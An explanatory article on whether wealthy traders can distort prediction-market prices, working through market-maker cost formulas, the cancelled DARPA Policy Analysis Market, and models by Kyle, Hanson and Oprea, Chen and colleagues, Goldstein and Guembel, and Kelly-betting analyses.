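# Can wealthy traders distort prediction markets? Manipulation of market-style forecasts, and of hypothesis mixtures

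## How bets become a probability, and what a manipulator wants

A prediction market is a market in contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. People trade them on elections, interest rates, wars, sports and the takings of new films. A contract that pays $1 or nothing should sell for roughly its chance of paying, so journalists, investors and researchers read its price as a probability. The University of Iowa opened an early election market in 1988. Its contract paid 2½ cents for each percentage point of the popular vote that a candidate won, so the price implied an expected share of the vote rather than a chance of winning. The markets have since grown. On Polymarket, an online exchange founded in 2020, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, count 588 million trades by 2.48 million accounts between November 2022 and March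 2026, worth about $24.6 billion.

Anyone with money can move such a price, and some people would gain from a false one. Economists have disagreed for more than twenty years about whether those people can succeed in distorting it. The answer also matters for forecasters that average many hypotheses and give more weight to those that have predicted well. Chen and Vaughan (2010) proved in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* that a large class of prediction markets can be interpreted as algorithms that learn from the advice of several experts. Such a forecaster is therefore a kind of market whose traders are hypotheses, and some of those hypotheses might also make predictions for the sake of their influence.

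### A dollar if it happens

The basic contract, called "winner-takes-all" in *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004), pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. A risk-neutral trader cares only about her average winnings. If she thinks a candidate has a 60% chance of winning, the contract is worth 60 cents to her, so she buys below that price and sells above it. Other traders do the same around their own estimates, and the price settles where buying and selling balance.

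Wolfers and Zitzewitz point out that treating that price as a probability assumes traders are risk-neutral. They find this reasonable for small stakes, but less so where the event affects the traders' wealth. A factory owner who fears a tariff might knowingly overpay for a contract on the candidate who promises one, because the contract pays out just when the factory suffers. The economist Charles Manski also showed that when traders differ in their beliefs and appetite for risk, the price does not uniquely identify their average belief, a result that *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) summarises.

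In practice, prices are decent but uneven estimates of probability. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe find that money spent on Polymarket contracts priced below 10 cents lost about 19 cents on the dollar, though the estimate is imprecise and becomes a gain of 4 cents if every event counts equally. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, finds that sports prices on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, match true frequencies well in the middle of a contract's life but drift away from them near its end. The fit also varies with the subject and the size of the trade, according to *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026). A price can therefore be wrong without manipulation, and showing that someone distorted it requires knowing roughly where it would have stood otherwise.

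### Who quotes the price

On most exchanges, including Polymarket, traders deal with each other. Buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and the exchange executes a trade whenever a bid meets an ask. Someone who wants to drive the price up has to buy every standing offer below the target. Suppose sellers are offering 1,000 contracts at 52 cents, 1,000 at 60 and 1,000 at 68. Buying all of them takes $1,800. If there were only ten contracts at each price, it would take $18. The cost of moving the price depends on how many orders other people have left waiting and how quickly they post new ones. A whale, a participant with far more capital than others in the same market, can clear a thin order book, one with few waiting orders, all at once.

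The alternative is an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and adjusts it by a fixed formula as people trade. Traders can then buy or sell at any hour, even when no one else is trading, and anyone can calculate in advance how much it will cost to move the price.

The best-known formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson devised. Chen and Vaughan give it in two equivalent forms. In one, the program keeps a running total

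C = b·ln(e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b)),

where Y and N are the numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts that traders hold. A buyer pays whatever amount the purchase adds to C, and the price of "yes" at any moment is e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b)). In the other form, a trader who moves the price from p to p′ ends up with b·ln(p′/p) if the event happens and b·ln((1−p′)/(1−p)) if it does not. Both numbers are net of what the trader paid, and one of them is always negative.

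The parameter b sets how much money it takes to move the price, so doubling b doubles the cost of any given price change. A larger b also raises the operator's maximum loss, which is b·ln 2 in a market with two outcomes and a starting price of 0.50, or $693 when b is 1,000.

Other formulas behave similarly. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) studied Manifold, a platform that uses a constant product rule. The program holds a reserve of "yes" and "no" contracts. It turns a buyer's money into equal numbers of both, adds them to the reserve, then gives the buyer just enough "yes" contracts to restore the product of the two reserves. With 1,000 of each in reserve, the price is 0.50, and raising it to 0.70 takes about $528.

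### What a push costs

Under the logarithmic rule with b = 1,000, a trader who wants to raise the price from 0.50 to 0.70 has to buy about 847 "yes" contracts, at an average of 60 cents each. This costs b·ln(0.5/0.3), or about $511. If the event happens, the contracts pay $847 and the trader gains $336. If it doesn't, the trader loses the $511. If the true probability is 0.50, these outcomes are equally likely, and the trader's expected loss is about $87.

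That $87 is b times the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which is the expected loss in logarithmic score from stating one probability when another is true. For a yes-or-no event with true probability q and stated probability p,

KL(q‖p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1−q)·ln((1−q)/(1−p)).

With q = 0.5 and p = 0.7 it comes to 0.087.

The next trader, who knows that 0.50 is right, buys 847 "no" contracts for $336, which returns the price to 0.50. She expects to gain the $87 that the first trader expects to lose, so pushing the price away from 0.50 has in effect given other traders an incentive to push it back. The market maker breaks even whatever the outcome.

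How attractive that offer is depends heavily on the size of the push:

| Push from 0.50 to | Outlay | Expected loss if 0.50 is true | Stake needed to push it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | $105 | $5 | $95 |
| 0.70 | $511 | $87 | $336 |
| 0.90 | $1,609 | $511 | $588 |

A trader who corrects the 40-point distortion expects to earn 87 cents on each dollar staked. Correcting the 5-point distortion brings an expected profit of only about five cents per dollar, and the money may stay locked up until the event is decided. A modest distortion therefore costs little to create, and traders may not find it worth correcting.

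### Manipulators and their lookalikes

A manipulator is a trader who accepts expected losses to move a price because the false price benefits them elsewhere. In the example, that is anyone who values a twenty-point change in the displayed price at more than $87. Several other kinds of trader might place the same order.

An insider, such as a campaign aide who has seen a very bad private poll, also moves the price sharply. But the aide is an informed trader who trades to make money and moves the price towards the truth. Insiders' trades improve the forecast, though people may object that they are unfair.

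Some traders are simply wrong. Wolfers and Zitzewitz cite evidence that traders in political markets buy and sell in line with their party loyalties. A loyalist who sincerely overrates her candidate loses money on average, just as a manipulator does, and no one can tell the two apart from the record of trades. Their eventual profit or loss is not a reliable guide either, because the manipulator in the example makes $336 half the time and then looks well informed. But unlike a manipulator, the loyalist has no outside stake in the price and no reason to renew her bet each time others push the price back down. If her orders carry no information about the outcome, economists call her a noise trader.

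The manipulator also differs from a trader who tricks others to make a trading profit. Veiga and Vorsatz (2008), in *Aggregation and Dissemination of Information in Experimental Asset Markets*, programmed a robot that bought ten shares early in each trading period and sold them later, in the hope that people would mistake the early purchases for a sign of inside knowledge. This scheme works only if other traders follow and the robot sells before the truth comes out. A manipulator in the sense used here can hold the contracts to the end, lose everything on them and still gain overall.

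A manipulator could have several motives. The familiar case is elections, where Wolfers and Zitzewitz mention candidates who bet on themselves at long odds to create a "buzz". This could help because supporters give money and time more readily to someone who seems to have a chance. Veiga and Vorsatz start from the worry that if officials consult a price before they act, a false price might change their decision. Somebody with a plan to hide might also pay to make the planned event look unlikely. That last motive came up in the best-known political fight over a prediction market.

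### The Policy Analysis Market

In 2003 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, was about to open a public market in Middle Eastern politics. *DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence* (Looney, 2004) describes the design. Traders would have bet on economic health, civil stability and military activity in eight countries, and on combinations of these. The government would have acted as market maker, at an expected loss. Individual bets could not exceed $100. The designers hoped for 10,000 traders by January 2004.

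The project's website also showed sample contracts on events such as the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack. On 28 July two senators read these out to reporters. In the transcript, *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference* (2003), Wyden asks why terrorists would not go online and bet, either to "mislead American authorities about their plans" or to raise money. The next day the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, told a Senate committee that the programme would end. According to The Washington Times (2003), he had learned of the programme from that morning's newspaper.

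Wyden's question conflates two kinds of trader. A terrorist who bets on his own attack for profit is an insider, and his bets would raise the price of the contract and give him away. Hanson, who worked on the project, told Reason magazine, "We're bribing them to tell us what they are going to do." His reply does not address the manipulator, a terrorist who bets against his own attack to hide it.

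Stiglitz (2003) raised the second worry from an economist's perspective in *Terrorism*, a Los Angeles Times article published two days after the cancellation. He wrote that anonymous trading could let someone manipulate the price, especially with few participants, and so create a false sense of security or a false alarm. Without anonymity, he argued, people who knew something about terrorism would be reluctant to trade on it, and the market would have no purpose.

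The objection does not fit the actual project. Rasooly and Rozzi note that the market would not have let anyone bet on where or when terrorists would strike, and Looney thinks contracts on attacks were never likely. But the objection is a serious one for markets in general, as the arithmetic above shows. Suppose plotters push a contract on their planned attack from 0.50 down to 0.30, with b = 1,000. They know the attack is coming, so they are certain to lose $511, which is trivial beside the cost of the attack. A position limit, which caps how much one participant may hold in one contract, would do little to stop them. At $100 per account they would need six accounts, and Wyden had noticed that opening one took only a user name and a deposit. The same limit would also restrict honest traders who wanted to push the price back up.

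Honest traders could restore the price to 0.50, the probability supported by the public evidence. They could not raise it to 1, because only the manipulators knew it should be that high.

Fear of manipulation was at most one reason for the cancellation, though some later accounts, including Veiga and Vorsatz's, present it as the reason. The senators talked mainly about waste and the immorality of betting on atrocities. Still, DARPA's release, *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003), quotes the agency's director listing "Can futures markets be manipulated by adversaries?" among the project's unsolved problems. The market, which Hanson (2007) called a "thwarted experiment" in *The Policy Analysis Market*, never opened, so it provided no evidence on whether it could be manipulated.

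### Free money for whoever corrects the price

The standard reply to Stiglitz's worry is that traders can profit by correcting a false price. If a contract worth 50 cents sells for 70, anyone who knows this can sell it, expecting to profit, and will keep selling until the price is right. Wolfers and Zitzewitz judged in 2004 that this motive had usually been enough, because none of the known attempts at manipulation had much discernible effect on prices beyond a short transition. In some formal models, the manipulator's losses also attract better-informed traders. Rasooly and Rozzi are less optimistic because they moved prices themselves and could still detect the effects 60 days later.

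The argument holds only if somebody knows that the price is false. A trader who sees a jump to 0.70 may wonder whether the buyer knows something, and if she raises her estimate to 0.65, she will stop selling once the price falls to that level. On some subjects, only a small group of people knows enough to tell that the price is wrong. Wolfers and Zitzewitz give the example of Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, where poor public information misled traders along with everyone else.

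Informed traders must also have capital and be willing to risk it. To earn an expected $87, the corrector in the example puts up $336 and loses all of it half the time. She also runs the risk that the manipulator returns and pushes the price further from the truth before the event is decided. In 2004 Wolfers and Zitzewitz thought these markets were too small for informed traders to run short of money. That was easy to believe of the Iowa market, which capped each trader at $500, but it is harder to assume when one side is a very wealthy trader.

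Timing matters as well, because a price that recovers on Thursday is no help to an official who acted on it on Wednesday.

Finally, traders must trust the settlement, the step at which someone declares the outcome and the contracts pay. Looney records the objection to the Policy Analysis Market that Congress would never have let anyone collect on a bet that the attacks of 11 September would happen. He dismisses it because such contracts were unlikely to exist, but the reasoning applies generally. If traders see only an even chance that a winning contract will be honoured, a $1 contract on an event with a probability of 0.40 trades at about 20 cents, and informed trading will not raise the price. Honest confusion about the outcome can also do damage. In 1994, Iowa ran a market on how many Senate seats each party would win, and the day after the election a Democratic senator became a Republican.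 Worse, a manipulator might target the declared outcome instead of the trading.

Whether these conditions hold is an empirical question, and it helps to measure four things separately. The initial shift is how far the push moves the price, which is twenty points in the worked example. Persistence is how much of that shift remains after an hour, a day or a month. If the price has fallen from 0.70 to 0.55 by the next morning, later trades have undone fifteen of the twenty points, a reversion of 75%. Cost is the manipulator's expected loss of $87, not the $511 they must have at hand, and it grows if they have to keep renewing the push. The effect on users is whether anyone who relied on the price came to believe or do something different. Even a ten-minute push can have this effect if a campaign takes a screenshot of the price during that time, while a two-month distortion has no effect on users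 if nobody consults the market.

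## Models in which manipulators attract better-informed traders

*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) formalizes the idea that a manipulator's losses attract better-informed traders. It takes a standard model of insider trading and adds a trader who cares where the price ends up. In this model, the manipulator's average target does not affect the price, and more uncertainty about her target can make the price more accurate.

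### One informed trader and a crowd to hide in

The standard model comes from Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985). In its simplest version, traders have one round to trade an asset worth v. Everyone knows that v follows a bell curve with mean p₀ and standard deviation s, but only the informed trader knows v itself. For a $1 contract, v is best read as the probability a fully informed person would give to the event.

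Noise traders place a random order u, with mean zero and standard deviation n. The informed trader sees v but not u, and chooses an order x. A market maker sees only the total, x + u, and sets one price for filling it. Unlike an automated market maker, this one considers what the total order might reveal about v. Competition leaves market makers with no profit on average, so the price equals the expected value of v given the total order.

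Kyle solves the model by supposing that the price responds to orders in a straight line:

p = p₀ + λ(x + u).

The informed trader then expects to make (v − p₀ − λx)x, which is largest when x = (v − p₀)/(2λ). He stops well short of pushing the price all the way to v, because every extra contract raises the price he pays for the others. The market maker knows that he trades this way and works out how much of a typical order is information and how much is noise. Only one value of λ is consistent with both calculations:

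λ = s/(2n).

The informed trader's expected profit is ns/2, all of which comes from the noise traders. He needs their orders to hide his own, because without them the market maker could infer v directly from his order.

Suppose the starting price is 50 cents, s is 10 cents and n is 800 contracts. Moving the price by one cent takes 160 contracts, and the informed trader expects to make $40. If noise trading doubles, the market maker reacts half as strongly to each contract, so the informed trader doubles his orders and his expected profit doubles. The price is exactly as accurate as before, because in Kyle's single round, observing the price always removes half of the initial variance in v, however much noise there is.

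Kyle also models trading over many rounds. The informed trader releases his information gradually, and by the end the price reflects all of it. A random push to the price therefore wears off during trading, as long as someone who knows v stays in the market.

### Adding someone who wants a particular price

Hanson and Oprea give the manipulator an ordinary trading profit plus a quadratic preference about the price, which means that her dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance between the price and her target. Kyle's single round is enough to reproduce both of their results, if the manipulator knows nothing special about v. Let her target be t and her payoff be

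(trading profit) − w(p − t)²,

where w measures how much she cares. The others don't know t, but they know that it has mean t̄ and standard deviation τ. The market maker works out the order m̄ that she will place on average and subtracts it from the total before reading anything into it:

p = p₀ + λ(x + u + m − m̄).

Given that rule, her best order is

m = 2w(t̄ − p₀) + w(t − t̄)/(1 + wλ).

The first term, m̄, is the part everyone expects. The second depends on how far her actual target is from the average target, t̄, and only this term affects the price. A manipulator who is known to want a price of 90 cents therefore has no more effect on average than one who is known to want 60 cents.

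To the market maker, the unexpected part of her order is simply more noise. The formula for λ keeps its shape, with n replaced by a larger number z:

λ = s/(2z), where z² = n² + (wτ/(1 + wλ))².

To continue the example, suppose that the manipulator's target averages 70 cents with a standard deviation of 15 cents, and that w is 5,000, so a price 20 cents from her target bothers her as much as losing $200. Then z is 1,000 contracts, it takes 200 contracts to move the price by a cent, and the market maker expects her to buy 2,000. Suppose also that the true value is 54 cents, so the informed trader buys 400 contracts, and that the noise orders cancel out.

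| Manipulator's target | She buys | Total order | After subtracting 2,000 | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 cents | 1,400 | 1,800 | −200 | 49 cents |
| 70 cents | 2,000 | 2,400 | 400 | 52 cents |
| 85 cents | 2,600 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 55 cents |
| She stays out | 0 | 400 | −1,600 | 42 cents |

With the average target, the price is 52 cents, the same as it would be without a manipulator. She still buys 2,000 contracts because the market maker will subtract them whether or not she buys them. If she stayed out, the price would fall by ten cents, as the last row shows.

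The table also shows that an individual manipulator can still move the price. One whose target is 15 cents above average raises it by three cents. *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, distinguishes between this ex post effect, with everyone else's behaviour held fixed, and the ex ante effect, averaged over everything the manipulator might have wanted. The claim that manipulators improve accuracy is only about the ex ante effect. Manipulators and insiders can both move the price because the market maker cannot tell their orders apart, and an unexpected order for 200 contracts moves it by a cent whoever sends it. But an insider's unexpected orders move the price towards the true value, while a manipulator's are equally likely to move it in either direction.

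### Why more noise can mean a better price

So far the manipulator has raised the informed trader's expected profit from $40 to $50, of which $18 now comes from her and $32 from the noise traders. She has not made the price more accurate, since it still removes half of the initial variance. The extra profit is an incentive to gather more information, but it has no effect if the informed trader already knows everything there is to know.

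The manipulator makes the price more accurate when the informed trader has to pay for his information. Suppose he can learn a share r of the variance in v at a cost of $25 × r². Before costs, he expects to earn r·s²/(4λ), so he keeps investigating until his marginal cost, 50r, equals his marginal profit, s²/(4λ). He learns about 86% of the variance without the manipulator and all of it with her, which reduces the price's root-mean-square error from about 7.5 cents to 7.1.

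The gain is small in this example and depends entirely on uncertainty about her target. If everyone knew that she wanted 70 cents, the market maker would subtract her whole order, she would lose nothing on average, and the informed trader would stop at 86% as before.

### What the result needs

*Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2004), an early version of the paper, lists several of the conditions in its abstract, including risk-neutral traders who can put effort into becoming informed. According to the blog post, the theory offers no "absolute guarantee", only a reasonable presumption.

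To correct for manipulation, the market maker has to know roughly what manipulators want. In the example, an unsuspected manipulator with a target of 70 cents buys about 760 contracts and raises the price by almost five cents, at an expected loss of about $36. Expecting a manipulator who isn't there is just as harmful. If the market maker expects one to buy 2,000 contracts, the price ends up ten cents too low, so a false rumour of manipulation can distort a price by itself. Traders could learn to make these errors cancel out over many similar markets, but that is less plausible for a single election in which one very rich trader appears for the first time.

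The other traders also need enough money. Kyle's market maker can fill an order of any size, but on an exchange, or with an automated market maker, somebody has to sell to offset the 2,000 contracts. At 52 cents, each sale ties up 48 cents, or $960 in total. The informed trader needs capital too. Suppose he can afford to respond to any given mispricing only as strongly as he did before the manipulator arrived. The manipulator's orders then add noise without adding any informed trading. The price removes only about 39% of the initial variance instead of 50%, so the manipulator now makes the price less accurate. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) finds that whales can shift prices in proportion to their share of the market's capital. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) found in laboratory experiments that well-funded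 manipulators could destroy a market's ability to pool information.

If there is nothing more to learn, more money for informed traders doesn't improve average accuracy, and the manipulator may still mislead people on a particular occasion. If nobody could know anything about v, Kyle's market maker would ignore orders and the price would never move. But an automated market maker would still raise its price when she bought, and the traders who might correct it would have only the public evidence to go on.

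Kyle notes that extra noise leaves the price no less accurate only because the informed trader is risk-neutral. A risk-averse trader would not increase his bets in proportion to the noise, so the price would become less accurate. A risk-averse market maker who sells the manipulator 2,000 contracts will want to be paid for risking a large loss if the event happens. If the charge is one cent per contract for every 1,000 contracts ordered, her order raises the price by two cents even though everyone expected it, so her average target does affect the price.

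Finally, Kyle's model assumes that noise traders ignore the price, but real bettors may buy because it is rising. In *A continuous-time Kyle model with price-responsive traders* (2026), weak feedback of this kind leaves a single equilibrium close to Kyle's, but stronger feedback can amplify price movements and allow several equilibria. A manipulator who pushed up the price in such a market might prompt others to buy, and so need to buy less herself.

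Trading on Kalshi provides some evidence that losing bettors subsidise informed traders, as the theory requires. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, estimated Kyle's λ from 41.6 million trades on the exchange. They found that traders systematically overbet on "yes" in markets that mostly settle "no", and that the surplus market makers earn from this bias helps to cover their losses to informed traders. If market makers competed as fiercely as Kyle assumes, they would anticipate the bias, subtract it from the order flow and earn nothing from it. Their profit suggests that real markets do not fully subtract even a push that recurs all the time.

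### When the manipulator is the one who knows

The manipulator in the example above had no information of her own. In *Market manipulation with outside incentives*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2014) study one who has some. In their example, a public health agency runs a prediction market on whether flu will be widespread and uses the market price to decide how much vaccine to buy. A vaccine maker knows something about the coming flu season, but also sells more vaccine if the market price is high.

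The market uses a logarithmic market scoring rule and has two traders, Alice and Bob, who each receive a private signal and trade once. Alice, who plays the vaccine maker, trades first. Her signal is either high or low, and a high signal indicates that widespread flu is more likely. Besides her trading profit, she receives a payment that rises with the final price, and Bob knows this. Bob has no outside stake, so his best move is always to set the final price to what he believes, given his own signal and what he infers from Alice's trade.

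For example, suppose that b is 1,000, that the two signals are independent, and that Alice's is equally likely to be high or low. The chance of widespread flu is 60% if her signal is high and 40% if it is low. Each percentage point on the final price is worth $9.60 to her. If she convinces Bob that her signal is high when it is low, the final price rises by 20 points on average, which is worth $192.

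Alice would not always trade honestly if Bob assumed she did. With a low signal, she could move the price to 0.60 instead of 0.40. This would reduce her expected trading profit by about $81 (b times the KL divergence between the two prices) but earn her $192.

But Alice can still make her high signal credible by overstating it. With a low signal, moving the price to 0.70 would cost her the full $192, so she would gain nothing by lying. With a high signal, the same move costs only about $23, because 0.70 is much closer to what she believes. In this equilibrium, Alice moves the price to 0.70 when her signal is high and to 0.40 when it is low. Bob can therefore infer her signal, and he corrects the price using both signals. When Alice overstates, the price is too high until Bob corrects it, but the final forecast contains everything that either of them knows. In exchange for credibility, Alice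 leaves more trading profit to Bob. Chen and colleagues compare this to the economist Michael Spence's job-market model, in which able workers prove their ability by getting an education that less able workers would find too expensive.

Such a revealing equilibrium exists if and only if the highest price Alice would quote to convince Bob that her signal is high is at least as high when her signal really is high as when it is low. Independent signals always satisfy this condition, but correlated signals may not. Suppose the agency places a large order whenever the final price passes 0.50, and either trader's high signal is enough to take it there. If the two signals usually agree, an Alice with a high signal expects Bob to have one too, so the order will probably go ahead whatever she does. With a low signal, she expects Bob's to be low as well, so whether the order goes ahead probably depends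 on whether she deceives him. She is then willing to quote a higher price with a low signal than with a high one, so no quote can show Bob that her signal is high.

Even when a revealing equilibrium exists, there may be others that hide Alice's information. With the numbers above, she could move the price to 0.60 whatever her signal. Bob would learn nothing from this and would rely on his own signal. If he also treated any other move as proof of a low signal, she would have no reason to deviate. But that would be an odd belief, because moving to 0.71 would cost an Alice with a low signal more than she could gain. If Bob sees 0.71, he should therefore conclude that her signal is high. An Alice with a high signal would then give up about $28 to gain $96, so she would deviate and reveal her signal. Chen and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to argue that revealing equilibria are more natural,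 though it does not eliminate every hiding equilibrium in their game.

All of this requires Bob to know that Alice has an outside stake. If he is unsure and the possible stake is large enough, her trades can no longer fully reveal her signal. If Alice has a high signal and no outside stake, she has no reason to overstate it, so she moves the price to 0.60. If she has a stake and a low signal, she can make the same move at a cost of $81. Bob therefore can't be sure that a price of 0.60 means her signal is high.

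In Hanson and Oprea's model, uncertainty about the manipulator makes her useful, because other people can find out the truth and an unpredictable manipulator makes it profitable for them to do so. Here the same uncertainty does damage, because Bob cannot investigate Alice's signal. Secrecy about traders' motives is therefore less harmful in an election market, where anybody can commission a poll, than in a market on a company's unpublished sales.

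### When the decision makes the false price true

In the models so far, the price does not affect v. In *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices*, Goldstein and Guembel (2008) drop that assumption and find a manipulation that makes a profit from trading in the market alone.

Their market is a version of Kyle's with two rounds of trading in a company's shares. The company is considering an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad, and its manager watches the market for clues. A speculator may or may not know which it is. Suppose the investment would add $12 million to the company's value if good and destroy $10 million if bad, and the speculator is informed half the time. With no further news, the manager should invest, for an expected gain of $1 million. But heavy selling would imply that the speculator has either bad news or none. The investment's expected value would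 then fall to about minus $2.7 million, and the manager would cancel it.

An uninformed speculator can exploit this by short selling, which means selling borrowed shares and profiting if the price falls. In six cases out of nine, the market maker and manager conclude from the first sale that the speculator has no good news. The price falls at once to the value without the project, and the speculator makes no profit. In two cases out of nine, a noise trader's purchase hides the first sale, and a second sale then persuades the manager to cancel the project. The speculator has sold at a price that still included the project and buys back at one that doesn't. In the remaining case, noise trading hides both sales and the project goes ahead. The speculator still gains a little, because the price after the first round included the value of information that the market was expected to supply, and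 the speculator knew that none was coming.

If the manager already knew whether the project was good, an uninformed speculator would never trade in the first round. With these numbers, an uninformed speculator sells more than 80% of the time when the manager relies on the price. When the speculator is uninformed, the sale cuts the company's expected value from the project from about $333,000 to $111,000. Prices still help the manager on average, because otherwise the manager would ignore them and the scheme would stop working.

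Buying without information doesn't pay in this market. It might persuade the manager to go ahead with a bad project, but that would reduce the value of the shares the speculator had just bought. A prediction market may not have this asymmetry, because its contracts pay on an event rather than on a company's value. Someone who buys contracts on a project's launch gains if the high price encourages the manager to launch it, even if the launch is a mistake.

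Hanson and Oprea's correcting trader is of limited help here, because once the manager has cancelled, the low price is accurate and anyone who bet against it loses. Goldstein and Guembel consider two remedies that change sellers' incentives. Regulators could make short selling somewhat more expensive. Informed sellers earn more per sale than uninformed ones, so a moderate charge might drive out only the uninformed, though too high a charge would keep bad news out of the price. Alternatively, the company could commit to investing after moderate selling and cancelling only after heavy selling. This would expose uninformed sellers to losses, but the company would have to go ahead with some projects that the selling had given it reason to doubt.

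## Models in which limited capital leaves the price distorted

In Hanson and Oprea's model, traders who know that a price is wrong can bet as much as they like against it. Real bettors have limited money and dislike risking all of it. In most models that include both limits, other traders correct only part of a manipulator's distortion of the price, and how much remains depends on her share of the money in the market.

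### Beliefs weighted by wealth

The simplest of these models contains only Kelly bettors, who size their bets to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. Losing half of one's money lowers this logarithm by as much as doubling it would raise it. A Kelly bettor therefore stakes more when the price is further from her own probability, but never stakes everything unless she is certain. Over a long enough series of bets, she almost surely ends up richer than someone with the same beliefs who sizes bets differently.

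Suppose that a bettor has wealth w, believes that the event has probability q and can trade at price p. If she buys x "yes" contracts, she will have w + (1 − p)x if the event happens and w − px if it doesn't. She chooses x to maximise

q·ln(w + (1 − p)x) + (1 − q)·ln(w − px),

which gives

x = w(q − p) / (p(1 − p)).

A negative x means that she buys "no" contracts instead. Every "yes" contract needs somebody on the other side, so the price settles where all these orders add up to zero. The factor p(1 − p) is the same for everyone and drops out, which leaves

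p = Σwᵢqᵢ / Σwᵢ.

*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) shows that the price is the average of the bettors' beliefs, weighted by wealth. A bettor with 30% of the money therefore has 30% of the influence on the price.

Suppose the traders in a market have $1,000 in total. One wealthy trader has $300 of it and bets as if the probability were 0.90, while everyone else believes it is 0.50. The price is 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.62. The wealthy trader stakes about $221 on 357 "yes" contracts, and the others stake about $135 on the matching "no" contracts. If the true probability is 0.50, the wealthy trader loses about $43 on average.

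The other traders are sure that the price is wrong and expect to earn 32 cents on each dollar they stake, but they stop betting while the price is still 12 points too high. At a price of 0.50 the whale would want 480 contracts, and anyone who sold them to her would take on risk for no expected profit. The others will therefore sell to her only at a price above 0.50. The extra amount she pays compensates them for the risk, and it has to be larger when her orders are larger relative to their wealth.

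A whale who bets as if the probability were 0.90 needs half of all the wealth to move the price to 0.70. If she cares little about her money, she could stake all of it, as a Kelly bettor does when certain of the outcome, and would then need 40% of the wealth. If she has 30%, staking everything raises the price from 0.62 to 0.65 and her expected loss from $43 to $69. Over many bets, such losses would shift wealth, and so influence, to the other bettors, but this can't happen within a single election.

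The assumption of logarithmic utility affects the size of the distortion more than whether it occurs. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, tried other common forms of risk aversion. When beliefs spanned only ten percentage points, the price usually stayed within about one point of the average belief. A whale's bets are much further from everyone else's, so the price tracks the average belief less closely. In the example, doubling everyone's risk aversion raises the price from 0.62 to 0.64, and halving it lowers the price to about 0.59.

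The result changes when traders are risk-neutral. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2004) studies traders who put their whole budget on whichever side looks underpriced. The price then equals the share of money held by traders whose beliefs are above it. If everyone except the whale believes something between 0.49 and 0.51, the price stays in that range, because the whale's 30% is too little to support a higher one. To push it higher, she would need more than half of the money. If the others' beliefs are instead spread evenly from 0 to 1, the same whale moves the price to about 0.59. Her influence therefore depends on how closely the other traders agree, whereas with Kelly bettors only the average belief matters.

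### When other bettors trust the price

The bettors so far ignore what the price might tell them. Many real bettors are more cautious and stake only a fraction c of the Kelly amount, a practice called fractional Kelly betting. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is exactly equivalent to a full Kelly bet by someone whose belief is cq + (1 − c)p, an average of her own estimate and the price. The price among such bettors is

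p = Σcᵢwᵢqᵢ / Σcᵢwᵢ,

so influence now depends on wealth multiplied by confidence.

If all the other traders bet entirely on their own views, a whale with 10% of the wealth who bets as if the probability were 0.90 moves the price from 0.50 to 0.54. If the others instead give their own views a quarter of the weight and the market price three quarters, their 90% of the wealth has only as much influence as 22.5% would. The whale then has about 31% of the total influence (10/32.5), and the price is about 0.62.

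This happens through feedback. The whale's purchases first raise the price to 0.54. The others see this, raise their estimates to 0.53 and bet less against her, so the price rises to about 0.57. They then raise their estimates again, and so on. Each step is 67.5% as large as the one before, because the others hold 90% of the wealth and give the price 75% of the weight in their estimates. The steps add up to 12.3 points, about three times the original four. By the end the others put the probability at 0.59. A pollster who asked them would conclude that most of the money roughly agreed with the price, although the others' only new information was the whale's trading.

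The table shows the price for whales of different sizes, all betting as if the probability were 0.90 against others who started at 0.50.

| Whale's share of wealth | Others trust only themselves | Half weight on own view | Quarter weight on own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 10% | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| 30% | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

Deference also makes manipulation cheaper. Suppose a whale wants to move the price to 0.62 in a market with $1,000. If the other traders trust only their own views, the whale needs $300 and has an expected loss of $43. If they give their own views a quarter of the weight, it needs $100 and has an expected loss of about $15.

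The multiplier requires the whale to be more confident than everyone else. Kets, Pennock and colleagues show in *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds* that if all bettors defer to the price equally, the price is again the plain wealth-weighted average. If the whale also staked only a quarter of the Kelly amount, the price would return to 0.54. But a manipulator has no reason to defer to a price she is trying to change.

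The other traders usually have good reason to defer to the market price. Beygelzimer and colleagues mention an online forecasting contest, ProbabilitySports, in which the simple average of all predictions beat 99.7% of the participants. They also argue on statistical grounds that a bettor who has seen t independent observations, and thinks the market has seen t′, should give her own view a weight of t/(t + t′). A weight of one quarter therefore means crediting the price with three times as much evidence as she has. That may usually be about right, but it may be badly wrong just after a whale has traded. If the others recognised that the whale had pushed up the price and went back to their own estimates, the price would fall to 0.54.

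In Manski's market, partial deference to the price doesn't help the whale, because it doesn't change the price. If a risk-neutral trader thinks the price is too high and moves her estimate part of the way towards it, she still thinks it is too high and still bets everything. Deference helps the whale only if traders bet less when they think the price is less wrong.

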